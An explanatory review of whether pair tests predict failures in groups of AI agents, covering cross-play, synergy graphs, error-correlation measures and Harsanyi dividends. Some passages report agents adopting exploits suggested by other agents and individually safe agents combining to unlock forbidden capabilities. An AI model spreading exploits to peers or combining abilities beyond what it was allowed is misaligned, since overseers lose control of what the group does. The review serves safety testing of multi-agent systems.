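# Can pairwise compatibility scores predict failures in groups of AI agents?

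## What would it mean to predict a team's failure from its pairs?

An AI agent is a computer system, such as a chess program or a self-driving car, that observes an environment and acts in it, usually in pursuit of a goal that a person has set. The agents that companies now run in groups are mostly of a newer kind, built around a large language model (LLM), a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Additional software lets the model run code, look things up, keep notes and send messages. A team is two or more agents that share a task or affect one another's work. Testing two agents together is easy, but testing every possible team soon becomes impossible as the number of available agents grows. Developers would therefore benefit from knowing how well results from pairs predict results from larger groups.

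Teams of AI agents are already in everyday use. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, runs sub-agents that message each other directly and claim tasks from a shared list, with no person in between. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on whether teams beat single agents and calls it mixed and highly dependent on the task. In the paper's own experiment, teams of up to five copies of one model worked through twenty programming subtasks. Extra members generally sped up the work when eighteen of the subtasks were independent of each other, but hardly at all when sixteen were interdependent.

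Developers combine agents in a few ways. In voting, every agent answers the same question separately and a rule, often a simple majority, turns the answers into one. In discussion, or debate, the agents read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. In a pipeline, each agent receives what the previous one produced. For example, a forecaster passes a number to a buyer, who passes an order to a factory scheduler. A common variant adds a coordinating agent that hands out subtasks and assembles the results. In an open population, many agents exchange messages, as on a marketplace or a forum, and nobody decides in advance who will deal with whom.

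### Failures that belong to the team

A team-level failure is a bad outcome of the whole group, such as a wrong joint answer or a bad practice that spreads from member to member. The definition does not specify a cause because different mechanisms can produce the same outcome.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute for organisations that control all the agents they run, illustrates this with invented cases. In one, five fraud-detection agents all derive from the same base model. Fraudsters find a phrasing that the model misreads, and all five agents approve the transactions. Their agreement looks reassuring, but no agent influenced any other. The failure has a common cause, meaning that something outside the agents makes them fail together. Here it is an unfamiliar input that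 exposes a weakness they share. In another case, a panel of agents drafts a marketing plan, and the failure comes from influence between members. One agent argues early for social media, the rest go along with it, and the plan leaves out trade shows and business partnerships.

Influence between agents is easy to find in real runs. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, classified 3,211 failed multi-round runs on medical questions, coding, finance and other tasks. Isolated first-round mistakes mattered less than failures to correct an error or to reach a sound joint decision, and many problems emerged only after the agents had seen their peers' answers. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* reports that groups of agents often fail in pipelines, where later agents see only what earlier ones pass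 on, and that these failures cannot be attributed to any single agent. Bad practice can also spread outside the laboratory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reproduces a reasoning trace in which an OpenAI agent uses exploits that other agents had suggested.

Reid and colleagues write that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents" and that individual behaviour alone cannot predict how a group will fail. Both statements compare single agents with groups, so they leave open whether testing the agents in pairs would predict the group's failure.

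The formal proofs leave the same gap, because their examples have only two agents. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that agents that are safe alone can form an unsafe system. In their example, one agent only sends a number, and the other runs a dangerous program if it receives one particular number and otherwise stops. Each is harmless alone on every input. The danger depends on whether the two numbers match, so no list of approved agents can be right for every combination, though a table of approved pairs could be, at least for teams of two. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, reaches a similar conclusion with two agents that each have one ability, where the two abilities together unlock a forbidden third, and a pair test would catch that too.

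### Why test pairs?

A pairwise compatibility score measures how well two agents work together, or how differently they fail. A tester can compute it without running the whole team. One common kind measures how often two models get the same questions wrong. A pairwise prediction is a forecast for a group based only on its members' individual and pair results.

Predicting failure from pairs is attractive because there are fewer pairs than possible groups. A set of *n* agents contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triples, and 2ⁿ − 1 groups of any size, counting single agents but not the empty group.

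| Agents | Pairs | Triples | All non-empty groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 31 |
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,048,575 |

Testing ten agents singly and in pairs takes 55 tests, about a twentieth of the 1,023 needed to test every possible combination. For twenty agents, it takes 210 tests instead of more than a million. Pair tests are also easier to keep up to date. When an eleventh agent joins the first ten, the tester has ten new pairs to test, compared with 1,023 new groups of two or more.

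These counts are too low for many real teams. Order matters in a pipeline, and ten agents give 720 ordered triples, compared with 90 ordered pairs. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that outputs vary dramatically when the order changes. The same agent can also respond differently to the same input, so Reid and colleagues advise testers to repeat a simulation many times from the same starting point. They also warn that a new tool or a reworded prompt in effect makes a different agent, which needs to be tested again.

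A group's size may change how it behaves. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied interacting populations of agents. The strength and form of the resulting biases varied with population size, according to the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya's *Group size effects in multi-agent large language model (AI) systems* (2026). The behaviour of a pair may therefore be a poor guide to the behaviour of a population of fifty.

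### When every pair works and the trio does not

Suppose a kitchen circuit can carry 20 amps, and a toaster, a coffee maker and a microwave draw 9 amps each. Any two can run together, drawing 18 amps. With all three on, the load is 27 amps and the breaker trips. Someone who tested each appliance alone, and then every pair, would find nothing wrong.

Some AI teams may be like this kitchen. This is logically possible. In Spera's framework, a team is unsafe exactly when its members' combined abilities include some minimal dangerous set. If such a set contains three abilities and three agents hold one each, every pair is safe but the trio is unsafe.

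Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, found failures that appeared only when three changes were combined, though inside single agents. They tested updates to an agent's memory, instructions and tools in groups of three, running all eight combinations from no update to all three. In 716 triples, the seven smaller combinations were all acceptable, but 18 of those triples became unsafe when all three updates were active. This is good evidence that software of this kind can fail even when every pair of parts is acceptable, but it is weak evidence about how often this happens with separate agents.

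With separate agents, a pair test also has to specify what the tester supplies in place of the missing agents, because that partly determines how many agents a failure "needs". Reid and colleagues imagine a retailer whose sales agent predicts a 300% surge in demand for retro games consoles. The stock agent orders heavily, assuming prices won't change, while the pricing agent raises them by 250%. Customers stop buying, and the warehouses fill up. The failure seems to need all three agents, because without the forecast there is no rush to order, without the price rise the consoles sell, and without the orders there is no pile of stock. Yet a tester who put the stock and pricing agents together and typed in the forecast by hand would see the same failure with only two agents.

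A failure that involves many agents can still be visible in pairs. In another of the guide's invented cases, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K", a purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000, a planning agent rearranges the factory, and a logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. This is largely an interaction chain, in which one member affects another through a third. A tester who fed an absurd figure into each handoff separately would learn that the receiving agent accepts it, and could infer that the error would spread down the chain.

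### What counts as success, and what a miss proves

A pair score succeeds if it predicts the results of untested groups better than the members' individual scores do. Strong agents tend to make strong teams, so a pair score that only tracks individual strength will look predictive without measuring compatibility. Individual scores can be quite informative, and they don't have to be simple accuracy. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026), for example, finds that a model's behaviour in games predicts its performance in realistic team settings.

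*Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026), from the Fudan Institute on Networking Systems of AI, applies a test close to this one. It selected teams of three from eleven open models of similar size for seven multiple-choice benchmarks. On held-out questions, teams picked at random averaged about 71.9% accuracy. Picking by individual accuracy raised the average by about 2.8 percentage points to 74.72%, and adding two pair measures raised it by a further 0.8 to 75.52%, with no benchmark getting worse. The pair measures thus helped slightly in choosing good teams, but a score could do that well and still be of little use for spotting the rare team that fails badly.

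A higher-order interaction is an effect of three or more members together that their individual and pair effects do not account for, on a stated scale. A missed pairwise prediction does not by itself establish one, because the pairwise score may have been too crude. In the kitchen example, if the tester records only whether the breaker tripped, every pair passes and the trio's failure comes as a surprise. If the tester reads an ammeter, the failure is predictable, because each appliance still draws 9 amps and three of them together exceed the breaker's 20-amp limit.

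Testing pairs too few times can also make a trio's failure look surprising when it isn't. Suppose each pair in a trio fails in 2% of runs, and a tester runs each pair twenty times. The chance of seeing no failure in all sixty runs is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%. In that case, the tester would not expect the trio to fail.

A common cause can also make a forecast wrong. In the fraud case, a forecast based on pair tests with familiar kinds of fraud would be badly wrong about the new scheme, even though none of the five agents affected another. Testing larger teams on the new transactions would only confirm that they fail. Running each agent alone on the same transactions would show that the agents had the problem before they were put in a team.

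## How are pair scores for AI agents computed, and what do they predict?

Testers compute pair scores either by letting two agents work or talk together and recording the results, or by giving each agent the same tasks alone and comparing the answers. The method limits which failures a score could reveal. The five fraud detectors with a shared weakness would look alike in solo tests, but the marketing panel's deference to its first speaker would show up only when its members talked.

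### Cross-play

The simplest interactive score is a table of results from pairing every agent with every other. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) named this procedure cross-play in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* and used it to expose a weakness of self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself.

A game with ten levers illustrates the weakness. Two players each pull a lever without communicating, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. A self-play agent settles on one of the nine and scores 1 point every time with its copy. A second agent from a separate training run will probably settle on a different lever, so the two score nothing together. With a stranger, the 0.9 lever is the better choice because it is the only one that stands out. Picking among the other nine at random scores 0.11 on average.

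The main experiment used Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and depend on hints. Agents that train together invent private codes. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a "blue" hint that means "play your leftmost card", which doesn't help with a partner that never learned the code. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with each of four methods, varying the network design and the random starting point, and ran 10,000 games for every pairing.

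| Training method | Average score with itself | Average with the other eleven | Average after dropping the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| Self-play with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Other-play shuffles the colour names separately for each player during training, so a code tied to a particular colour stops working. The extra task makes an agent predict whether its cards are safe to play or discard.

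All four methods look equally good when agents play with their own copies, and only the pair tests show a difference between them. An average over pairs can also hide which agents pair badly. In the third row, dropping one of the twelve agents raises the average by 3.4 points, which implies that this agent averaged less than half a point with the other eleven. It scored about 24 with its own copy, so that test would not have revealed the problem.

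Hu and colleagues present cross-play as an easier substitute for tests with people, and they checked it on twenty members of a board-game club. Each person played once with an agent trained with both additions and once with a strong self-play agent from earlier work. People averaged 15.75 points with the first agent and 9.15 with the second. The ranking was as expected, but the self-play agent scored lower with people than expected. It had averaged 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in their random starting point, more than twice its average with people. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough* (2026) examines whether pairing runs of one method is a hard enough test.

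Researchers have also applied the procedure to language models. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), coding agents write programs that play the cooperative games Hanabi and Yokai. The main measure is how well each program plays in both seats with independently written partners.

Hu and colleagues ran all their tests with two players. In the lever game, a table of pair scores would also determine the result for three players, because if A matches B and B matches C, all three have pulled the same lever. In Hanabi, pair scores might not determine the three-player result, because a third player also has to interpret hints meant for someone else, which two-player games don't test.

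Research on ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent joins teammates it has never trained with, does extend pair terms to larger teams. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Open Ad Hoc Teamwork with Cooperative Game Theory*, study teams whose size changes during a task. In the method they build on, the estimated value of the team's joint action is a sum:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *Q*ⱼ(*a*ⱼ | *s*) + Σ *Q*ⱼₖ(*a*ⱼ, *a*ₖ | *s*)

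Here *s* is the situation and *a*ⱼ is agent *j*'s action. The first sum has one term for each agent, and the second has one for each linked pair. If all pairs are linked, a team of five has five individual terms and ten pair terms, but no terms for larger groups. However, the system learns these terms from whole teams playing together, so they are not predictions from tests of pairs. Using the formula means assuming, without testing, that terms for larger groups are unnecessary.

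### Synergy graphs

Liemhetcharat and Veloso (2012), in *Modeling and Learning Synergy for Team Formation with Heterogeneous Agents*, forecast the performance of larger groups from that of smaller ones. They use "synergy" to mean how well a team performs, which differs from its meaning in information theory.

In a synergy graph, each agent is a point with a capability, described by an average and a spread. Links join some of the points. The distance *d* between two agents is the number of links on the shortest path between them, and agents close together work well together. The value of a pair is the sum of the two capabilities multiplied by a weight *w*(*d*) that shrinks with distance, for example 1/*d*. The value of a team *A* with *n* members is the average over its pairs:

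*S*(*A*) = [2 / (*n*(*n* − 1))] × Σ *w*(*d*(*a*, *b*)) × (*C*ₐ + *C*ᵦ)

Here *a* and *b* are the two agents in a pair, and *C*ₐ and *C*ᵦ are their capabilities.

Suppose agents X, Y and Z stand in a line, with links from X to Y and from Y to Z, and average capabilities of 5, 5 and 7. Each pair's value is the sum of its two capabilities times a weight of 1/*d*, where *d* is the number of links between them. X and Y have a value of 10, Y and Z have 12, and X and Z, who are two links apart, have half of 12, or 6. The trio's value is the average of the three, 28/3 or about 9.3, so adding Z, the strongest agent, slightly lowers the team's value from the 10 that X and Y had alone.

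The graph also restricts which patterns of compatibility are possible. If X works well with Y and Y with Z, then X and Z are at most two links apart and must work together tolerably. The graph therefore cannot represent two agents that each work well with a third but very badly with each other.

To learn a graph, the program starts with random links and finds the capabilities that best fit the observed results. It then adds or removes one link at a time, searching for a graph that makes those results more likely. Liemhetcharat and Veloso gave the program 100 results from each pair and triple and tested it on groups of four or more. The formula contains only pair terms, but the predictions were not strictly pairwise because the program also learned from triples.

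In the first set of tests, the simulated world was a synergy graph hidden from the program. The program chose five agents from a pool of six to ten, and its teams scored about 99.9 on a scale from 0 for the worst possible team to 100 for the best. When the task had five separate parts, the average fell to 89.65 and results varied widely between trials. High scores are unsurprising here because the larger teams' performance followed the same formula that the program was fitting.

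A second set of tests used a different world, in which simulated robots attempted actions with various chances of success. The chosen teams scored between 93 and 97, compared with 59 to 64 for ASyMTRe, an established method for forming robot teams. This is better evidence because the formula no longer described the world exactly. But ASyMTRe was designed to plan for a fixed number of outputs, while this test rewarded producing as many as possible. The world was also fairly easy for a pair-based score, because one action or two combined could produce the output.

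Pair scores can also go out of date. *Team Formation with Learning Agents that Improve Coordination* (Liemhetcharat and Veloso, 2014) presents a later version of the model, which replaces the distance weight with a coordination level that rises each time a pair trains together. A score measured before training would understate how well the pair works afterwards.

### Conversation graphs

Furuya and Kitagawa (2025), in *The Geometry of Dialogue*, built a graph from conversations between language models. They had every pair of ten small open models, some general and others specialised in mathematics or medicine, talk for up to five turns. They told the models to be as critical as possible while staying logical. A separate program turned each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and they used cosine similarity to measure how close the two messages in each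 turn were. A pair's score was the sum of these similarities, averaged over five conversations. Because the score is a sum, conversations that end early tend to score lower.

Furuya and Kitagawa then kept only the links at or above the median score and used the Louvain method, a standard algorithm, to find groups of closely linked models, which became candidate teams. When the conversations were about mathematics, one group contained both mathematics specialists and two general models from the Qwen family. When they were about medicine, one group contained two of the three medical specialists and a general model. These groups did nearly as well as teams picked by hand.

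| Team | Mathematics tests, % correct | Medical tests, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random teams of three | 48.2 | 60.7 |
| Best single model, voting over ten answers | 56.1 | 67.1 |
| Group found from conversations | 56.7 | 73.8 |
| Specialists picked by hand | 56.9 | 76.4 |

Random teams were easy to beat because some of the ten models were very weak, and the random average comes from only five teams. The mathematics team scored 0.6 points higher than the best single model, and the medical team scored 6.7 points higher. The method also does not rank the groups it finds, so choosing the right one still takes some knowledge of the models. The other two groups from the mathematics conversations scored 37.4% and 41.3% on the mathematics tests, both below the random average.

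The score came from conversations between models, but in the teams each member answered alone and a majority vote decided the answer. The experiment therefore shows that conversations can reveal which models share a specialty, but not that models with smooth conversations work well as a team. Furuya and Kitagawa acknowledge that two models could get a high score simply by agreeing with each other. That kind of agreement would worsen a failure like the marketing panel's.

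### Comparing agents that never meet

The remaining scores need no interaction. They rest on the idea that a vote can correct one member's mistake only if the other members do not make it too. The longest-used measure is Yule's *Q*, which the statistician Udny Yule published in 1900. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions:

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A right** | 60 | 15 |
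| **Model A wrong** | 10 | 15 |

*Q* multiplies the two cells where the models share a result, subtracts the product of the two cells where they differ, and divides by the sum of both products:

*Q* = (60 × 15 − 15 × 10) / (60 × 15 + 15 × 10) = 750 / 1,050 ≈ 0.71

A value of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 is the maximum. A negative value means the models tend to fail on different questions. These two models are both wrong on 15 questions, twice the 7.5 expected if their errors were independent, so a second opinion from B is less useful than you would expect from B's accuracy.

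*Q* becomes unstable when failures are rare. Suppose each model gets 3 of the 100 questions wrong. *Q* is −1, the best possible value, if none of the errors coincide, but 0.92 if one does. A hundred tasks would therefore provide very little evidence about whether two highly reliable agents fail together.

*Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) compared ten measures, including Yule's *Q*, with the accuracy of whole teams of classifiers, which are programs that sort items into classes. Four of the ten measures were averages over pairs. In simulations where all members were about equally accurate and all pairs about equally alike, every measure closely tracked the team's gain in accuracy over its best member, with rank correlations from 0.94 to 0.99 in absolute value.

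The agreement disappeared on real data. Kuncheva and Whitaker built 14,700 teams of three classifiers to tell benign from malignant breast tumours, giving each classifier in a team a different set of measurements. The correlation between average *Q* and the gain from majority voting was only −0.17. The best of the ten measures, which was not a pair measure, reached 0.38. They concluded that the measures had "no useful predictive value" in that experiment. They suggest this may be because voting improved little on the best classifier, which left little gain to predict.

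Averaging over pairs can also hide which classifiers make the same errors. In one of their constructed examples, three classifiers each get 18 of 30 items right. The average *Q* is −0.16, which suggests that their errors tend to fall on different items, yet the majority vote is right on only 17 items, fewer than any member alone. The separate pair values show that the first two classifiers are very alike, with a *Q* of 0.75, while each differs from the third, with values of −0.72 and −0.50. The first two outvote the third on eight items that only the third gets right.

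Shipp and Kuncheva found similar results when they compared ten measures with ten ways of combining classifiers. Only two measures correlated reasonably well with the accuracy of majority voting. One was the double fault, the share of items that both members of a pair get wrong. They noted that this measure is indirectly tied to accuracy, because weak classifiers make more errors and therefore more shared errors. The correlation may reflect the classifiers' individual strength as much as their compatibility.

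The language-model version of this approach is C²-MAS, the selection method in *Which Models Work Well Together?*, which chose teams of three from eleven models. It adds a second pair measure to *Q*, the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). For each question, a model assigns probabilities to the answer options. If *p* and *q* are two models' probabilities, then

JSD(*p*, *q*) = *H*((*p* + *q*)/2) − (*H*(*p*) + *H*(*q*))/2

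where *H* is entropy, a measure in bits of how spread out the probabilities are. The result is 0 when the two models assign identical probabilities and 1 when they put all their probability on different options. It captures something that *Q* leaves out. Two models that choose the same wrong option can outvote a third that is right, but two that choose different wrong options cannot.

C²-MAS puts individual accuracy and the two pair measures on a common scale, then adds them with a weight of 1 for accuracy and 0.13 and 0.05 for the pair measures. On four of the seven benchmarks, it chose the same team as accuracy alone would have, so the whole 0.8-point improvement came from the other three, where the gain averaged 1.87 points. The improvement was largest when a combiner trained on earlier questions merged the models' answers, and it fell to 0.24 points when the models' probabilities were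 multiplied together. On six further benchmarks, the improvement was 0.31 points.

These gains fit the earlier results on classifiers. Pair measures help a little once accuracy is known, partly because there is little room left to improve. They are still worth computing because the most accurate of the eleven models also tended to be the most alike. A developer who picks the three most accurate is therefore likely to get models with overlapping weaknesses.

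Yule's *Q* needs questions with known answers, and the JSD, as used here, needs questions with a fixed list of options. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a measure that needs neither. They collected replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well the replies of each pair compressed together, as a file-compression program would shrink them. If *C*(*x*) is the compressed length of text *x*, and *xy* is the two texts joined, the distance is

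NCD(*x*, *y*) = [*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))] / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))

If two replies compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 650 bytes when joined, their distance is (650 − 400)/500, or 0.5. Similar replies have a smaller distance because the compressor can reuse patterns from the first in the second. Length and the mix of characters also affect the distance. To remove their influence, Tieman and Markou scrambled the order of each reply's bytes, measured the distances again, and kept only the part of the original distance that the scrambled distance did not explain.

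They then checked whether this score predicted how often two models would choose the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks. The average correlation was −0.216 after controlling for the models' accuracy and for how similar their replies were in meaning. On all ten benchmarks, pairs that differed more shared fewer wrong answers. However, the correlation explains only about 5% of the variation between pairs, and it shrank to −0.128 and −0.106 with two better measures of meaning. Removing each model's own typical level from both the score and the shared errors strengthened the correlation to −0.257, which suggests that the score reflects something about the pair and not only about the individual models.

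A weak signal across 703 pairs can still help choose a team because there are so many possible teams. Tieman and Markou scored all 501,942 possible teams of five and picked the 200 with the most varied members. Under majority vote, these teams gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 from other teams whose members were equally accurate. They also gave slightly more correct answers, 72.4 compared with 71.6.

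Of the studies that compare solo answers, this one comes closest to predicting team-level failure, because it counts wrong joint answers and holds individual accuracy fixed. Its evidence is weaker for the worst cases, where all five members are wrong. The selected teams had only 0.39 fewer such cases per 100 questions, and overlaps between pairs do not alone determine how often a whole team is wrong. In these cases, the selected teams seemed less likely to agree on the same wrong answer, but the margin of error was wide enough that there may be no difference.

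The benefit also depended on the voting rule. When four of the five members had to agree before the team gave an answer, the selected teams answered fewer questions and were no more accurate on those they answered. Tieman and Markou leave interacting agents to future work. When agents interact, one model's output becomes another's input, so a bias the models share could grow with each exchange, and comparing solo answers would not show by how much.

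## When does a group effect go beyond its pairs?

To say that a team fails more often than expected from its pair results, a tester needs a rule for turning those results into a forecast for the whole team. Cooperative game theory, which studies how groups of players create and share value, has a standard rule. It assigns every group a Harsanyi dividend, which is the part of the group's result left after subtracting the contributions of all its smaller subgroups.

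Let *v*(*S*) be the result of a team *S*, such as its success rate, and *d*(*T*) the dividend of a group *T*. The team's result is the sum of the dividends of every group inside it, from the empty group up to the team itself:

*v*(*S*) = Σ *d*(*T*)

A group's dividend is like a bonus or penalty that a team receives only when it includes every member of that group. *Values of Games for Information Decomposition* (2022) describes any game as a sum of these dividends.

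Adding and subtracting the results in turn recovers each dividend:

*d*(*S*) = Σ (−1)ᵏ *v*(*T*)

The sum runs over the same groups, and *k* is the number of members of *S* that *T* leaves out. For three agents A, B and C, with ∅ for the empty team, it becomes

*d*(ABC) = *v*(ABC) − *v*(AB) − *v*(AC) − *v*(BC) + *v*(A) + *v*(B) + *v*(C) − *v*(∅)

The alternating signs remove everything that belongs to a smaller group. For example, A's own dividend is part of the trio's result, two pair results and A's solo result, so the formula counts it 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 times. *Coalition Free Energy and Adaptive Precision in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2026) gives a short proof for groups of any size. Mathematicians call the same quantity the Möbius transform, and *shapiq* (2024) notes that every game has exactly one set of dividends.

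### Three agents that do worse than two

Suppose each of three agents solves 30% of tasks alone, each pair solves 50%, and an empty team solves none. Each pair's dividend is 0.50 − 0.30 − 0.30 + 0 = −0.10. Setting the trio's own dividend to zero gives a pairwise prediction of 3 × 0.30 − 3 × 0.10 = 0.60, or 60%. If the trio solves only 35%, its third-order dividend is 0.35 − 0.60 = −0.25. Adding a third agent to any pair then lowers the success rate from 50% to 35%, although the pairwise prediction was a rise to 60%.

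The value assigned to the empty team affects both the pairwise prediction and the third-order dividend. On a test with four answer options, random guessing scores 25%, so a tester might reasonably assign the empty team that value. The pairwise prediction would then be 85% instead of 60%, and the third-order dividend would be −0.50.

Third-order dividends are also hard to measure. The formula combines seven measured results, and their random errors accumulate. With 100 independent runs for each of the seven teams in the example, the standard error is about 13 percentage points, so a dividend of −25 points is only about two standard errors from zero. Reducing the error to 5 points would take about 640 runs per team. Pérez-Reche (2026) warns in *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* that estimates of higher-order terms are generally noisy and that the amount of data they require grows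 exponentially with the order.

### Percentage points or logarithms?

Using dividends assumes that contributions add up, which cannot remain true for success rates as teams grow. With the same individual and pair dividends, seven agents would solve 0% of tasks and eight would solve −40%.

The choice of scale can determine whether a group effect exists. Suppose a system makes errors on 2% of tasks, and each of three additional agents doubles the rate. Adding one agent gives 4%, adding two gives 8% and adding all three gives 16%. In percentage points, the third-order term is 16 − 3 × 8 + 3 × 4 − 2 = +2. On a logarithmic scale it is zero, because the base-2 logarithms of 2, 4, 8 and 16 are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and 4 − 3 × 3 + 3 × 2 − 1 = 0. The pair terms are also zero, so the agents do not interact on this scale.

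A third option is log-odds, the logarithm of the error rate divided by the success rate. The forecasts from singles and pairs differ slightly on the three scales:

| Scale | Pairwise prediction for the trio | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 14.0% | 16% |
| Log-odds | 15.6% | 16% |
| Logarithm of the error rate | 16.0% | 16% |

Percentage points are usually the better scale for a developer deciding whether to deploy a team, because they convert directly into failures. In 1,000 tasks, the trio makes 160 errors, 20 more than the additive forecast of 140. Someone has to deal with those extra errors regardless of the result on a logarithmic scale.

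To find out whether agents affect one another, a researcher needs a different scale, on which agents that do not affect one another would have a dividend of zero. If a team succeeds whenever at least one member does, that scale is the logarithm of the failure rate, because the failure rates of independent agents multiply. In the earlier example, two independent agents that each fail 70% of the time would both fail 49% of the time. The actual pairs fail 50% of the time, so independent attempts would produce almost all of their −0.10 dividend. The trio still falls short of the pairwise prediction, which on this scale is a success rate of about 64%, even further above the actual 35%.

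On a log scale, a forecast can exceed 100%. For example, six doublings of a 2% error rate would give 128%. Log-odds avoid this problem, but neither scale works for a rate of zero, which is what a tester gets when no pair fails. Percentage points do work at zero, though measuring more finely is often better than changing the scale. In the kitchen example, recording amps instead of breaker trips changes the third-order dividend from 1 to 27 − 3 × 18 + 3 × 9 = 0.

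The tester should choose the scale and the acceptable error before the larger teams run, since a tester who picks the scale afterwards can often make an effect appear or vanish. Pérez-Reche asks which simpler models are allowed, what they must reproduce and how closely. In the doubling example, the additive forecast is good enough if the acceptable error is 3 points, but not if it is 1.

### Measuring a pair inside larger teams

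The dividend of a pair describes two agents tested without the others. The Shapley interaction index instead averages the pair's effect over teams of every size. For agents *i* and *j*, and a group *S* of other agents, the pair's effect is

Δ(*S*) = *v*(*S* with both) − *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S* with *j*) + *v*(*S*)

The index is a weighted average of Δ(*S*) over all such groups, including the empty one, and each group size has the same total weight. *Faith-Shap* (2022) describes it as one of a family of such averages.

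For the three agents above, the pair's effect is −0.10 when the third agent is absent and 0.35 − 0.50 − 0.50 + 0.30 = −0.35 when it is present. The index is the average of the two, −0.225, which equals the pair's dividend plus half the trio's. *The Weighted Möbius Score* (2023) gives the general weights. For a pair, they are a third for each four-agent dividend, a quarter for each five-agent dividend, and so on.

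The index is assigned to a pair but includes higher-order effects, so calculating it requires testing larger teams. It also predicts the trio's success rate poorly. Adding the three indices to the individual success rates gives 0.90 − 0.675 = 22.5%, well below the actual 35%, because each pair's index includes half of the trio's dividend and the sum therefore counts that dividend one and a half times. Pair dividends are better suited to pairwise prediction.

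Wu and Yang (2026), in *Det-MASO*, calculated the index for a team of five agents. Each agent is a neural network that scores stocks and specialises in one kind of market, such as a calm rise or a crash, and a scheduler combines the scores with changing weights. Five agents form 32 coalitions, counting the empty one, so Wu and Yang could evaluate all of them instead of estimating the index from a sample. They measured each coalition's result by the average rank correlation between its combined scores and the stocks' returns over the following 20 trading days, and set the empty coalition's result to zero.

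They found the strongest positive interactions between trend-following and defensive agents, especially between the calm-rise and crash specialists. They report the sign of that interaction but not its size. A positive sign is weak evidence of how the two agents work as a pair, because with five agents only a quarter of the index comes from the pair alone. The rest comes from teams of three, four and five. As Wu and Yang note, a positive index guarantees only that the two add more together than separately in at least one coalition.

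Wu and Yang trained all five agents together, then formed each smaller coalition by dropping some agents' scores and rescaling the remaining agents' weights. The index therefore describes how the parts of one trained system combine, and two agents trained without the other three might combine differently. The same 32 results would also give every dividend, which would separate the effects of pairs from the effects of larger groups.

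### Outcomes, behaviour and mechanism

A dividend is calculated from results and does not show what caused them. People who report a "higher-order effect" may mean that outcomes are not additive, that the agents' behaviour is statistically dependent, or that a mechanism acts on three or more agents at once. Evidence for one of these is often not evidence for the others.

It is easiest to show that outcomes do not add up, because few systems are exactly additive. For example, in *INTER*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) calculated dividends inside four models that answer questions about images, treating the image and the text prompt as the two players. The average absolute dividend ranged from 0.06 to 2.10 across the models and two benchmarks. They took these positive values as evidence that the models use interactions between image and text. But an average of absolute values is positive if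 even one dividend differs from zero, so the size of the effect matters more than its existence.

Agents' behaviour is statistically dependent if knowing what some agents did helps predict what others did. This can happen without the agents influencing each other, as with the five fraud detectors.

A joint mechanism exists if an agent's response to one teammate depends on what another teammate does. For example, an agent might release a payment only when two reviewers both approve. Pérez-Reche would call this a third-order interaction, counting the responding agent as well as the two reviewers.

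*Disentangling high-order mechanisms and high-order behaviours in complex systems* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2022) shows that group behaviour can arise from a purely pairwise mechanism. In its example, three tiny magnets, or spins, can each point up or down, and each pushes the other two to point the opposite way. At least two must always point the same way, so the three can't all be opposite to one another. Every push acts between two spins, yet the total dependence among the three is significantly larger than the sum of the three pairwise dependencies.

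Even here, the pair statistics determine how the trio behaves. If the pushes are very strong, each pair agrees a third of the time, so one pair agrees on average. Since at least one pair always agrees, exactly one must agree every time, and the three spins never all agree. More generally, Pérez-Reche points out that a model fitted only to the pair statistics reproduces this system exactly. The trio therefore goes beyond its pairs if you add up the pair dependencies, but not if you fit a model to the pair statistics.

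A majority vote separates the claims in another way. Suppose three agents answer alone and their errors are independent. No agent affects another and their answers are statistically independent, but the team's result still has a third-order term. If *x*, *y* and *z* are 1 when an agent is right and 0 when it is wrong, the majority's result is

*xy* + *xz* + *yz* − 2*xyz*

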